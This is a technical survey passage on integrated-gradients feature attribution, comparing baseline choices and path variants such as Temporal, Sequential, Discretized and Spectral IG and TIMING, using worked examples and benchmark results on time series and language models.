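Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline. In their genetic study, Niwarthana and colleagues compared the ranks of the top 100 variants across five baselines from healthy people. The variance of these ranks was 68,400 for IG and 21,300 for expected gradients.

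#### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

For heart recordings, Getnet and colleagues use the resting heartbeat as the baseline, because cardiologists also judge a recording by how it differs from one at rest. A recorded segment can start at any point in a heartbeat, however. If the two segments are out of step, the main peak of one lines up with a flat stretch of the other, and $x - x'$ is large for reasons unrelated to the heart's condition. They therefore align the baseline with each input:

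1. Estimate the length of one resting heartbeat, $P$ samples, from the average interval between main peaks.
2. Shift the resting segment by $0, 1, \dots, P-1$ samples. For each shift, multiply it by the input sample by sample and add up the products.
3. Use the shift with the largest sum as the baseline, and compute IG as usual.

Their equation takes the absolute value of the sum, so it would also allow a baseline that closely matches the input when turned upside down. Their text describes the maximum without the absolute value, which is safer.

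Shifting the baseline in time doesn't stretch or compress its heartbeats. If the heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 120 times during a run, half of the running beats have no resting beat to match. The P and T waves, the small waves before and after the main peak, also move relative to that peak as the heart speeds up. The paper's main finding is that these waves get the highest scores in a network that infers physical exertion. The network may well rely on them, but a baseline aligned mostly by the main peak fits worst there, so the high scores may partly reflect misalignment.

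A baseline can also be an earlier window of the same series, which suits the question of why a prediction has changed.

### Changing the order in which values move

Changing the shape of the path changes how the attributions divide a fixed total. In the product model, suppose $x_1$ moves from 0 to 1 first while $x_2$ stays at 0. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0. When $x_2$ then moves from 0 to 1 while $x_1$ stays at 1, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 1, so $x_2$ receives the whole change in output. The attributions are $(0, 1)$ in this order and $(1, 0)$ if $x_2$ moves first.

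Both results satisfy completeness. On a plot with $x_1$ across and $x_2$ up, the attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and that of $x_2$ is the area above it within the unit square. Paths along which neither value ever decreases can therefore give any split from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. Since all of these splits satisfy completeness, a path design needs some other argument for the order in which it changes the inputs.

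#### Changing only the speed

*Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) keeps the straight path but changes its baseline and the speed of travel along it. The models' input is health records represented as sequences of codes. The baseline is the mean input embedding over a validation set, which keeps the intermediate points closer to typical embeddings. In tests on predictions of heart failure and early death in two collections of records, removing the top-ranked codes changed the output more than with other baselines, and keeping only those codes preserved the output better.

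They then replace $\alpha$ with $t^\theta$ and choose $\theta$ for each patient so that the scores concentrate on few codes. This reduced their measure of spread by 9–18%. But as Niwarthana and colleagues point out, the speed of travel does not affect a path integral. In the product model, each value gets

$$\int_0^1 t^\theta \cdot \theta\, t^{\theta-1}\, dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every positive $\theta$. With the correct weights, any effect of $\theta$ comes from approximating the integral with a limited number of points, and choosing the $\theta$ with the most concentrated scores means choosing among numerical errors. An implementation that took gradients at $t^\theta$ and gave them equal weight would change the scores more, to $1/(1+\theta)$ each, but they would add up to 1 only when $\theta = 1$. The results for the mean-embedding baseline do not depend on this step.

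#### Guided IG

Guided IG orders the movement by the size of the gradients, to keep the path away from regions where they are large and erratic. Starting at the baseline, it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point.
2. Among the values that have not yet reached their final level, choose those with the smallest gradients and move them towards it.
3. Multiply the gradient of each moved value by the distance it moved, and add the result to its attribution.

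At the start of the product example, both gradients are zero. Suppose the code breaks the tie by moving $x_1$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ stays at zero while the gradient with respect to $x_2$ grows, so $x_1$ keeps moving until it reaches 1. Then $x_2$ moves and gets all the credit. The attributions are $(0,1)$, but breaking the tie the other way would give $(1,0)$. Dividing the straight line into ten equal stretches and applying the rule within each reduces the imbalance, giving $(0.45, 0.55)$.

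A small gradient also doesn't mean that an input is plausible. Partway along the path, some time steps have reached their true values while others are still at zero, so the series may have jumps that no real recording has. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) adds that avoiding large gradients can discard useful information along with noise. The method is also slower, because the gradient at each point determines the next step, so the points can't go through the network in one batch.

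The evidence from images is inconsistent. On ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues ran a deletion test, in which the model's confidence should fall quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Guided IG did better than IG with all three of their networks, but it did worse with all six networks in Myana and colleagues' deletion test, also on ImageNet.

#### Paths along a learned manifold

Other methods train a generative model on the data and restrict the path to inputs that the model produces. The simplest use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. They encode the baseline and the input, move from the baseline's code to the input's code, and decode the codes along the way. They compute the attribution by multiplying the gradient at each decoded input by the step to the next one and adding up the results.

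Enhanced Integrated Gradients, first tried on RNA splicing, moves in a straight line between an autoencoder's codes for the baseline and the input. Manifold Integrated Gradients follows a geodesic, the shortest route along the surface of inputs that the decoder can produce. Another variant builds its path with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step.

Such a path could help when two heartbeats peak at different times. A good decoder can slide the peak from one position to the other, whereas a straight line would fade one peak out and the other in. But the values between the two positions rise and then fall as the peak passes, so the path is not monotone and sensitivity is no longer guaranteed.

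An autoencoder reconstructs its inputs only approximately, so the decoded path starts near the baseline and ends near the real input rather than exactly at them. Adding two short straight segments, one from the baseline to its reconstruction and one from the reconstructed input to the real input, restores completeness. If the autoencoder smooths away a small spike that the classifier relies on, much of the attribution will come from the last segment, where the autoencoder no longer constrains the path to plausible inputs.

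#### Spectral IG

Kim and colleagues designed Spectral IG for images, and it needs no generative model. It arranges the difference between input and baseline as a matrix. For a series, this would have one row per time step and one column per variable. Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into components:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component combines a pattern over time, $u_i$, with a set of weights for the variables, $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its strength. The path adds strong components before weak ones, on the reasoning that strong components hold the main structure and weak ones hold detail and noise. Component $i$ starts to grow at

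$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and reaches full size at $s_i + \omega$. The overlap $\omega$ is 0.4 by default. With singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the components grow from 0 to 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.54 to 0.94. At $\omega = 1$ they all grow together, and the method becomes ordinary IG.

A series of a single variable gives a matrix with one column, which has only one component. Spectral IG then follows the straight line and returns the same attributions as IG, so it can make a difference only for series with several variables. There it can also move values that should stay still. If the difference matrix is

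$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the value in the lower right corner is the same in the baseline and the input. On the Spectral IG path it rises to about 0.41 before returning, and it can pick up an attribution on the way. Sensitivity still holds, because a matrix with a single non-zero entry has one component and therefore a straight path.

Kim and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet. They scored each method by taking the model's average confidence as the top-ranked pixels appear one by one and subtracting its average confidence as they disappear, so a higher score is better.

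| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Enhanced Integrated Gradients | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The two manifold methods did no better than IG here, although their paths are meant to stay closest to the data. The quality of the autoencoder may explain this, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Spectral IG scored about twice as high as IG and took only 16% longer. But in a small pilot on text classification, it approached IG's results only when the overlap was large, making its path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues conclude that the ordering mainly suits images.

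#### Paths through observed examples

Niwarthana and colleagues take their intermediate points directly from the data:

1. Link each person in the training data to the five people with the most similar genotypes.
2. Choose a healthy person as the baseline, and find the shortest route through these links to the person whose prediction one wants to explain.
3. Move in a straight line between the embeddings of each person on the route and the next, adding up gradient times step.
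4. Repeat from several baselines and average the attributions.

Discretised paths for text replace each token separately with a real one, but here each point on the path is a real person's whole combination of variants. The method also requires every person on the path to match the baseline and the target wherever those two agree, so that unchanged variants get zero attribution. If no such path exists, it uses the straight line.

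This requirement is very strict. The baseline and the target differ at 612 of the 1,654 variants on average, so anyone between them must match both at the other 1,042 or so. Even a target's nearest neighbour differs from it at 198 variants, and all 198 would have to fall among the 612, which is practically impossible if the differences are scattered at random. Correlations between genes make it less unlikely, but with only 217 people the method would probably use the direct line most of the time. The paper reports an average route of 4.1 links, which is hard to reconcile with the rule, and acknowledges that its similarity figures do not show that longer routes exist under the rule.

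The method scored 0.39 in the paper's deletion test, compared with 0.48 for IG (lower is better). KernelSHAP, which follows no path, also scored 0.39 when it took its replacement values from observed genotypes. Some of the improvement over IG may therefore come from using real data rather than from the choice of path.

With continuous readings, the matching rule would exclude almost no routes, because two recordings rarely have exactly the same value at the same time step. Readings could therefore rise and fall along a route.

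All of these path designs keep completeness but differ in other properties. In the table, two values are interchangeable if they have the same baseline and final value and swapping them never changes the output.

| Method | Does an unchanged value always get zero? | Do interchangeable values always get equal scores? | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight path, any single baseline | Yes | Yes | Heart recordings, health records |
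| Guided IG | Yes | No | Images, genotypes |
| Learned manifold | No | No | Images, RNA splicing |
| Spectral IG | No | No | Images, small text pilot |
| Observed examples | Yes, with the matching rule | No | Genotypes |

Methods that work on embeddings also lose implementation invariance, because two networks can compute the same function of the original codes through different embeddings. Most of the evidence for bending the path on a time series therefore comes from other kinds of data.

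### Attributing to frequencies and other components

In a pulse recording from a wrist sensor, every time step mixes the heartbeat with the effect of arm movements, so a list of important time steps can't show which of the two the model used. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) proposes Cross-domain IG, which assigns scores to components of the series rather than to time steps.

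The user picks an invertible transform $T$ and writes the series as $z = T(x)$. With a Fourier transform, $z$ holds the strength and phase of each frequency. The method treats the model's output as a function of $z$ and converts each point back to a series before giving it to the model:

$$A_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} F\Big(T^{-1}\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)\Big)\, d\alpha$$

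Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, so each has a real and an imaginary part. The method computes an attribution for each part and adds the two. The scores again sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

For most transforms in the paper, this does not change the path at all. If the inverse transform is linear, then

$$T^{-1}\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big) = x' + \alpha(x - x'),$$

which is the ordinary IG path. The Fourier and wavelet transforms are linear. So is independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into sources, once one has fitted it. A split into trend and seasonal parts behaves the same way, because the series is the sum of its parts. The model therefore receives exactly the same intermediate series as in ordinary IG, and the implausible ones are still there.

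The difference is in how the method groups the contributions. Let $\bar g_t$ be the average gradient at time $t$, and let $c_{k,t}$ be the part of $x_t - x'_t$ that comes from component $k$. The contribution of component $k$ at time $t$ is $\bar g_t\, c_{k,t}$. Summing over components gives the IG score of a time step, and summing over time steps gives the score of a component.

For example, take the product model with the input $(2, 0)$ and a zero baseline. This series is the sum of a constant level of 1, which is its mean, and a drop that adds 1 to the first value and subtracts 1 from the second. The average gradients with respect to the first and second values are 0 and 1.

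| | Level | Drop | IG score of the time step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second value | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score of the component | 1 | −1 | Total: 0 |

Ordinary IG gives both time steps a score of zero, but the component scores show that the level raised the output by 1 and the drop lowered it by 1. Computing these scores required no new gradients.

Kechris and colleagues derive the same shortcut for the Fourier transform. They recover $\bar g_t$ by dividing each IG score by $x_t - x'_t$, which fails wherever a value equals its baseline, so it is better to store the average gradients. Their formula also appears to contain an extra factor of 2. With ordinary real gradients, this would make the scores add up to twice the change in output, which a completeness check would reveal.

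The cepstrum is an exception because it takes the logarithm of the Fourier coefficients, so a straight path between two cepstra is not a straight path between the series. Suppose one frequency has a strength of 100 and another 0.01. Halfway from a cepstrum of zero, their strengths are 10 and 0.1, so their ratio has fallen from 10,000 to 100. Weak frequencies, which are often noise, are therefore relatively stronger along the path than in the real recording, and there is no evidence that such series are more plausible. The baseline also changes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and a series of zeros therefore has no cepstrum. A cepstrum of zero corresponds instead to a single spike at the first time step.

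Unlike the bent paths above, Cross-domain IG has been tested on several kinds of time series. For one wrist recording, a model estimated the heart rate to within one beat per minute, and the scores were highest at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. For another, the estimate was off by 27 beats per minute, and the high scores fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the highest-scoring 3% of time steps changed it by 10. This comparison favors frequencies, since a pulse occupies only a few of them but nearly every time step. Deleting a random 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by only 9 beats per minute, so the ranking does find frequencies that matter. A harder test would compare this ranking with one based on the strength of each frequency, which needs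 no model.

In a seizure detector for brain recordings, keeping only the top-ranked source changed the predicted probability by 0.07, compared with 0.44 for a random source. Kechris and colleagues also compared transforms on public datasets by removing the top-ranked features one at a time and adding up the changes in output. On a dataset of epilepsy recordings, the cepstrum scored 0.80 and the Fourier transform 0.14. On Wafer, a set of sensor readings from chip manufacturing, the cepstrum scored 0.24 and the Fourier transform 0.77. These totals are hard to compare across transforms because removing one frequency alters every time step.

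Cross-domain IG can still improve the path through its choice of baseline. Kechris and colleagues use only a zero baseline in their experiments, but they point out that filtering chosen components out of the input could also produce a baseline. For the wrist sensor, the baseline could be the same recording without the arm movements. The path would then gradually restore the movements while keeping the pulse at its real strength, so each intermediate series would look like a recording from someone who moved less. The attributions would explain only the effect of the movements, because the pulse would be the same in the baseline and the input.

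## Moving one time step or one word at a time

A path that changes the whole input at once can produce a series or sentence unlike any in the data. Some methods therefore leave most of the input at its real values and move only one time step or word. Each step or word then has its own path, so the scores may not add up to the change in output.

### Temporal IG

Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, introduced Temporal IG as part of time_interpret, a library that extends Captum to time series. It works as follows:

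1. Cut the series off after step $t$.
2. Keep steps 1 to $t-1$ at their real values.
3. Move all the variables at step $t$ in a straight line from their baseline to their real values, and integrate the gradients as in IG.
4. Repeat for every $t$.

$$\mathrm{TIG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1},\; x'_t + \alpha(x_t - x'_t)\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

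Enguehard gets one score per time step by adding up the scores of the variables at that step and dividing by the overall size of the scores. Dividing keeps the ranking, but the results no longer reflect the size of the change in output, so the sums below are not divided.

The model has to accept shortened inputs. Recurrent networks do, because they process one step at a time, as do most transformers and any convolutional network that averages over time before its final layer. A network whose final layer expects exactly 48 hours does not, so the user has to fill the missing hours with baseline values. A model that accepts a short series may still handle it poorly. If every training record lasted 48 hours, a three-hour record is out-of-distribution before any interpolation starts. Temporal IG is better suited to models that make a prediction at every step, such as a forecast of blood pressure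 for each hour, because they are trained on records of many lengths.

With 48 time steps and 50 points per path, Temporal IG needs 2,400 gradient calls, compared with 50 for IG, although its shortened series are on average about half as long as the full series.

Within step $t$ this is ordinary IG, so the scores of the variables at that step add up to

$$\sum_d \mathrm{TIG}_{t,d} = F(x_1, \dots, x_t) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x'_t).$$

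Two model runs, without gradients, are enough to measure the effect of the newest readings on the output at time $t$ as a single score per step. The path affects only how that score is divided among the variables.

Only the last step's score describes the final prediction. Suppose a high lactate reading at hour 3 matters only once blood pressure falls at hour 10. The whole joint effect is then assigned to hour 10 and none to hour 3.

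In the product example, the sum of the scores depends on how the model handles a series with only the first value. If it multiplies whatever values it has received, its output after the first step is 1, compared with 0 if that step had the baseline value. The second step also changes the output from 0 to 1, so the scores are $(1, 1)$ and add up to 2. If the user instead fills in the missing second value with zero, the first step has no effect and the scores are $(0, 1)$.

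Filling in the baseline always restores completeness, because each step then starts from the output at which the previous one ended:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[F(x_1, \dots, x_t, x'_{t+1}, \dots, x'_T) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, x'_t, \dots, x'_T)\Big] = F(x) - F(x').$$

This is a single path that moves the time steps in chronological order. With a shortened series, the terms cancel like this only if adding a baseline step never changes the output.

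Shortening the series can also break sensitivity. Suppose a model returns 0 until it has received two values and then returns their product. The input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,1)$ differ only in the first value, and their outputs differ by 1. But the model returns 0 for any series of length one, so the first value gets a score of zero.

The library also has a more general tool, Time Forward Tunnel, which cuts the series off at each step $t$, runs any attribution method on the shortened series and keeps only the score of step $t$. Combined with IG, it moves all the steps up to $t$ together. In the product example with zeros filled in, it gives $(0, 0.5)$, so half the change in output is not attributed to either value.

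Enguehard reports no test results for Temporal IG in the paper. The method's best-documented result is its failure on the $f_3$ example, where it gave the first value the same non-zero score as IG did.

### Sequential IG

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) applies the same idea to text but keeps the whole sentence. If every word moves at once, the intermediate embeddings may form a sentence whose meaning is unclear or different from the original. Sequential IG therefore moves each word separately from a baseline embedding to its own, holding all the words before and after it fixed.

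The baseline is the mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word during training. Earlier work used the padding token, which fills up short inputs. Enguehard argues that the embedding of an untrained padding token may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. With $\mu$ as the mask embedding and $x_{i,j}$ as coordinate $j$ of word $i$, the score is

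$$\mathrm{SIG}_{i,j} = (x_{i,j} - \mu_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x_1, \dots, \mu + \alpha(x_i - \mu), \dots, x_N\big)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\, d\alpha.$$

For a sentence of $N$ words, moving one word at a time takes $N$ times as many gradient evaluations as IG. With 25 words and 50 interpolation points per path, that is 1,250 evaluations instead of 50. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics card to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 film reviews.

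Most of this computation is unnecessary. As Enguehard notes, the coordinate scores of a word add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{i,j} = F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}).$$

The word's score is therefore just the effect of masking it, and 26 ordinary model runs give the exact scores for 25 words. The intermediate embeddings affect the result only through numerical error.

In the product example, Sequential IG gives the scores $(1, 1)$ already seen for separate paths. To see why they add up to 2, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the changes in output when only the first or only the second value moves away from the baseline, and let $I$ be the extra change when both do. Then

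$$F(x) - F(x') = a_1 + a_2 + I, \qquad \mathrm{SIG}_1 = a_1 + I, \qquad \mathrm{SIG}_2 = a_2 + I.$$

The scores add up to $a_1 + a_2 + 2I$, which counts the interaction twice. In the product example, $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ and $I = 1$.

When two words repeat the same information, $I$ is negative and the scores add up to too little. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" each add 5 to the logit of a positive review, and the probability is 0.5 with both masked. The probability is 0.9933 with one word and 0.99995 with both. Masking either word lowers it by only 0.0066, so the two scores add up to about 0.013, although the words together raised the probability by 0.5. IG would give each word 0.25. Explaining the logit avoids the problem here, because the two words do not interact in the logit.

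Word scores still satisfy sensitivity, because if only one word differs from the baseline, masking it produces the baseline. They also satisfy a form of implementation invariance that IG on embeddings lacks, because they depend only on the model's outputs for sequences of real tokens, including the mask token. Two models that give the same outputs for all such sequences therefore get the same scores, even if their embeddings differ.

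Enguehard also claims that interchangeable words can get different scores, but the paper's example doesn't show this. If the same word appears in two positions and swapping the positions never changes the output, then masking either copy has the same effect, so both get the same score. Symmetry can fail only for single coordinates of different words. For example, let $F = x_{1,1}\, x_{1,2}\, x_{2,1}$, with all values going from 0 to 1. Swapping $x_{1,1}$ and $x_{2,1}$ doesn't change $F$, but $x_{1,1}$ gets 0.5 because it moves together with $x_{1,2}$, which belongs to the same word, while $x_{2,1}$ moves alone and gets 1.

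### Discretized IG

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, took a different approach. Discretized IG moves all the words at once, as IG does, but bends each word's path so that its intermediate points lie near the embeddings of real words. It builds the path backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. List the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary, 500 in the main setting.
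2. Choose one of them as the anchor.
3. Check each coordinate of the anchor. If it lies between the current word and the baseline, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with the current word's value moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of points.
4. Use the adjusted anchor as the next point on the path, and search again from the anchor.

The third step keeps the path monotone. There are two strategies for choosing the anchor. Greedy adjusts every neighbour and picks the one that moves least. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

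For example, let the current word be $(4,4,4)$, the baseline $(0,0,0)$ and $m = 4$, so that any out-of-range coordinate becomes 3. Neighbour A is $(3, 2, 9)$ and neighbour B is $(2, 4.5, 4.5)$. A has two coordinates in range and B has one, so MaxCount picks A. Adjusting the out-of-range coordinates moves A by 6 and B by about 2.1, so Greedy picks B.

The attribution is the sum of gradient times step along this path. Completeness holds for the exact integral, as it does for any continuous path. In the product example, if both positions hold the same word, the search finds the same path for both, and each gets an attribution of 0.5.

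But the numerical error can be large because the points are far apart. Suppose both values go from 0 to 1 through one anchor at 0.5. The gradients at the start of the two steps are 0 and 0.5, so each value gets $0 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the total is half what it should be. Adding points doesn't necessarily help, because the search then finds a different, longer path. When Sanyal and Ren went from 10 to 300 points, the completeness error of IG fell from 8.1% to 0.7%, but that of Discretized IG rose from 2.3% to 11.0%. They reduce this error by inserting midpoints between the anchors, but the midpoints aren't chosen to lie near words.

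Enguehard objects that the path doesn't need to be monotone for the sum to approximate the integral. That is right for completeness, but a non-monotone path can violate sensitivity, as the $x_1(1-x_2)$ example showed. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, warn that the search in Discretized IG can move far from both endpoints and still break the monotone condition. Their version first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looks for an anchor near each one. On sentiment models, they measured median completeness errors of 30% to 110% for Discretized IG and 15% to 31% for their own method. Errors of that size make either method's scores hard to read as shares of the output.

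| Method | Scores in the product example | What the scores add up to | Gradient calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | (0.5, 0.5) | Total change in output | $m$ |
| Temporal IG, short series | (1, 1) if the model multiplies what it receives | Effects of each newest step | $Tm$ |
| Temporal IG, baseline filled in | (0, 1) | Total change in output | $Tm$ |
| Sequential IG | (1, 1) | Effects of masking each word | $Nm$ |
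| Discretized IG | (0.5, 0.5) for identical words | Total change, with numerical error | $m$ |

### The original text experiments

Sanyal and Ren tested Discretized IG on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used three datasets (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and three measures. Log-odds is the average change in the log probability of the predicted class after masking the top 20% of words by attribution, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that class's probability after removing those words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so lower is better. Discretized IG beat IG and the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

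Those tests used the padding token as the baseline. Enguehard repeated them with both tokens and added Sequential IG. These are the log-odds on SST2:

| Baseline and method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Padding, IG | −0.95 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| Padding, Discretized IG | −1.22 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Padding, Sequential IG | −1.99 | −1.35 | −1.30 |
| Mask, IG | −1.96 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
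| Mask, Discretized IG | −1.69 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| Mask, Sequential IG | −2.02 | −1.62 | −1.19 |

With the mask token as the baseline, plain IG beat Discretized IG on log-odds and comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. For DistilBERT, changing the baseline improved IG by 1.0, and then switching to Sequential IG added only 0.06. So a better baseline could provide most of what Discretized IG had gained by bending the path, and do so more easily.

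The anchor search also seems to matter less than its design suggests. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the method scored −0.83 on IMDB with DistilBERT, compared with −0.88 for their best strategy and −0.45 for IG.

Sinha Roy and Kundu's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. They report better log-odds than IG and Discretized IG on all three datasets, but their method starts from the mask token, while the competing methods apparently start from the padding token, judging by near-identical scores in the earlier papers. In five of the six combinations that both papers cover, Enguehard's plain IG with a mask baseline scored better than their method, for example −1.96 against −1.65 for DistilBERT on SST2. This comparison is rough because the IMDB review samples differ, but it leaves little evidence that the bent path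 helps.

Sequential IG with the mask token beat IG on log-odds in eight of nine combinations, but this test favours it. Sequential IG scores each word by the effect of masking it, and the test masks the words with the highest scores. A good result shows that the effects of masking single words predict the effect of masking several, but not that the model's reasoning depends on those words in the way the scores suggest. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) left Sequential IG out of its experiments because the method gave no consistent improvement over IG on a RoBERTa model.

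### Tests on newer language models

The newest models on which anyone appears to have tested Sequential IG are from 2024. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models generate text one token at a time, using only the earlier tokens. The tasks were completing a factual sentence (Known), completing a related pair of words despite a distracting sentence in between (LongRA), and continuing a Wikipedia text (WikiBio). The scores below are averages over the six models, on a logarithmic scale where a random ranking gets 0 and higher is better. Occlusion hides parts of the input and measures the effect.

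| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

Sequential IG did worse than IG with every model on the first two tasks and better with five of the six on the third. The gap between Sequential IG and occlusion is odd, since the two should agree if they hide one token at a time with the same replacement and sum over the embedding coordinates. The implementations must therefore differ in one of these respects or in numerical accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence about moving one token at a time. Eight of the ten methods also have identical LongRA scores to four decimals for the two Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

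The measure itself is open to doubt. It hides tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can do better for that reason alone. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. Their experiments on Llama 3.1 and Mistral include IG but neither Sequential nor Discretized IG. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also test plain IG but neither variant, on models that include Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. IG gave more weight to an irrelevant story than to the passage containing the answer.

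For language models without a mask token, Enguehard suggests using the padding token as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that these models never learned to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information.

The mask baseline fits diffusion language models better because they generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, and so are trained on many masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses plain IG with this baseline on such a model, and says the path consists of states the model was trained on. Only the endpoints are such states, since a point halfway between the mask and a word is not a token. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the entire prompt and integrates over the activations of a chosen layer. The resulting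 scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt, so the method keeps the completeness that Sequential IG gives up.

### One changed value among unchanged neighbours

Changing one time step or word can make an input unrealistic even when the rest of it stays real. In a heart recording with hundreds of samples per second, moving one sample at the top of a peak to zero cuts a notch into the peak that no heart could produce.

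Suppose a normally distributed variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each reading depends on the past only through the previous reading, with which it has a correlation of 0.99. If the readings before and after step $t$ are both 1, the reading between them is on average about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Zero, the variable's most common value overall, is then ten standard deviations away. Temporal IG does slightly better because it removes the later reading. Given only the earlier one, the standard deviation is 0.14 and zero is seven standard deviations away. Plain IG shrinks all three readings together, so they at least stay close to one another.

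Temporal IG allows any baseline, so a user can set $x'_t$ to the previous reading. The path then starts from a patient whose values haven't changed since the last hour, which is usually plausible. The score measures the effect of the latest change instead of the level, so a reading that stays dangerously high gets a score of zero.

The objection is weaker for BERT, which was pretrained on sentences with masked words, although fine-tuning on film reviews normally involves no masks. But BERT splits rare words into pieces, and masking one piece leaves fragments that don't normally occur alone. In one of Enguehard's examples, the piece "ea" of "greasiest" ranks among the most important tokens. The model may also predict a masked word from its neighbours, as with "York" after "New", so that the word receives little attribution.

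Discretized IG has the opposite weakness, because it keeps each word near a real word but does not ensure that the words make sense together, as Sanyal and Ren acknowledge. Niwarthana and colleagues make the same point about genotypes, where moving each variant through valid values can still give a combination that no observed person has.

Changing one step of a time series does damage by creating a break on either side of that step. Moving a longer segment together also creates only two breaks, whatever its length. Moving segments, as TIMING does with random ones, is therefore a compromise between changing one value and changing them all.

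## Keeping random segments of the series intact

TIMING keeps random segments of the series at their real values and moves everything else from zero to its real value. It repeats this with many random draws of segments and averages the results. Jang and colleagues designed it to produce intermediate inputs closer to a real series, and to show how the output responds when one part of the series changes relative to another.

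### From a fixed mask to random segments

Let $M$ be a mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the series. A one marks a value that moves, and a zero marks a value that stays real. The path then starts at $(1-M)\odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and ends at $x$. Jang and colleagues call IG along this path MaskingIG:

$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M) = x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha\,(M\odot x) + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

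For a single mask, this is ordinary IG with the real series as the baseline, except that some values are set to zero. The scores add up to $F(x) - F((1-M)\odot x)$, and the retained values each score zero. In the product example, $F = x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$, a mask that moves only $x_1$ gives scores of $(1,0)$, because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which stays at 1.

One mask scores only the values that happen to move under it. RandIG therefore averages over random masks in which each value moves with probability $p$, independently of the others:

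$$\mathrm{RandIG}_{t,d}(x;p) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x,M)\;\big|\;M_{t,d}=1\big]$$

The condition after the bar means that the average for a value includes only the masks under which it moves.

In the product example, suppose $x_1$ moves. With probability $p$, $x_2$ moves too, and $x_1$ gets 0.5 as in plain IG. Otherwise $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ gets 1. The average is

$$p \cdot 0.5 + (1-p)\cdot 1 = 1 - \frac{p}{2},$$

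and $x_2$ gets the same. At $p=1$ everything moves and RandIG equals IG. As $p$ approaches 0, each value moves alone among real ones, and the scores approach $(1,1)$, the result of Sequential IG. So $p$ sets a point between moving everything at once and moving one value at a time.

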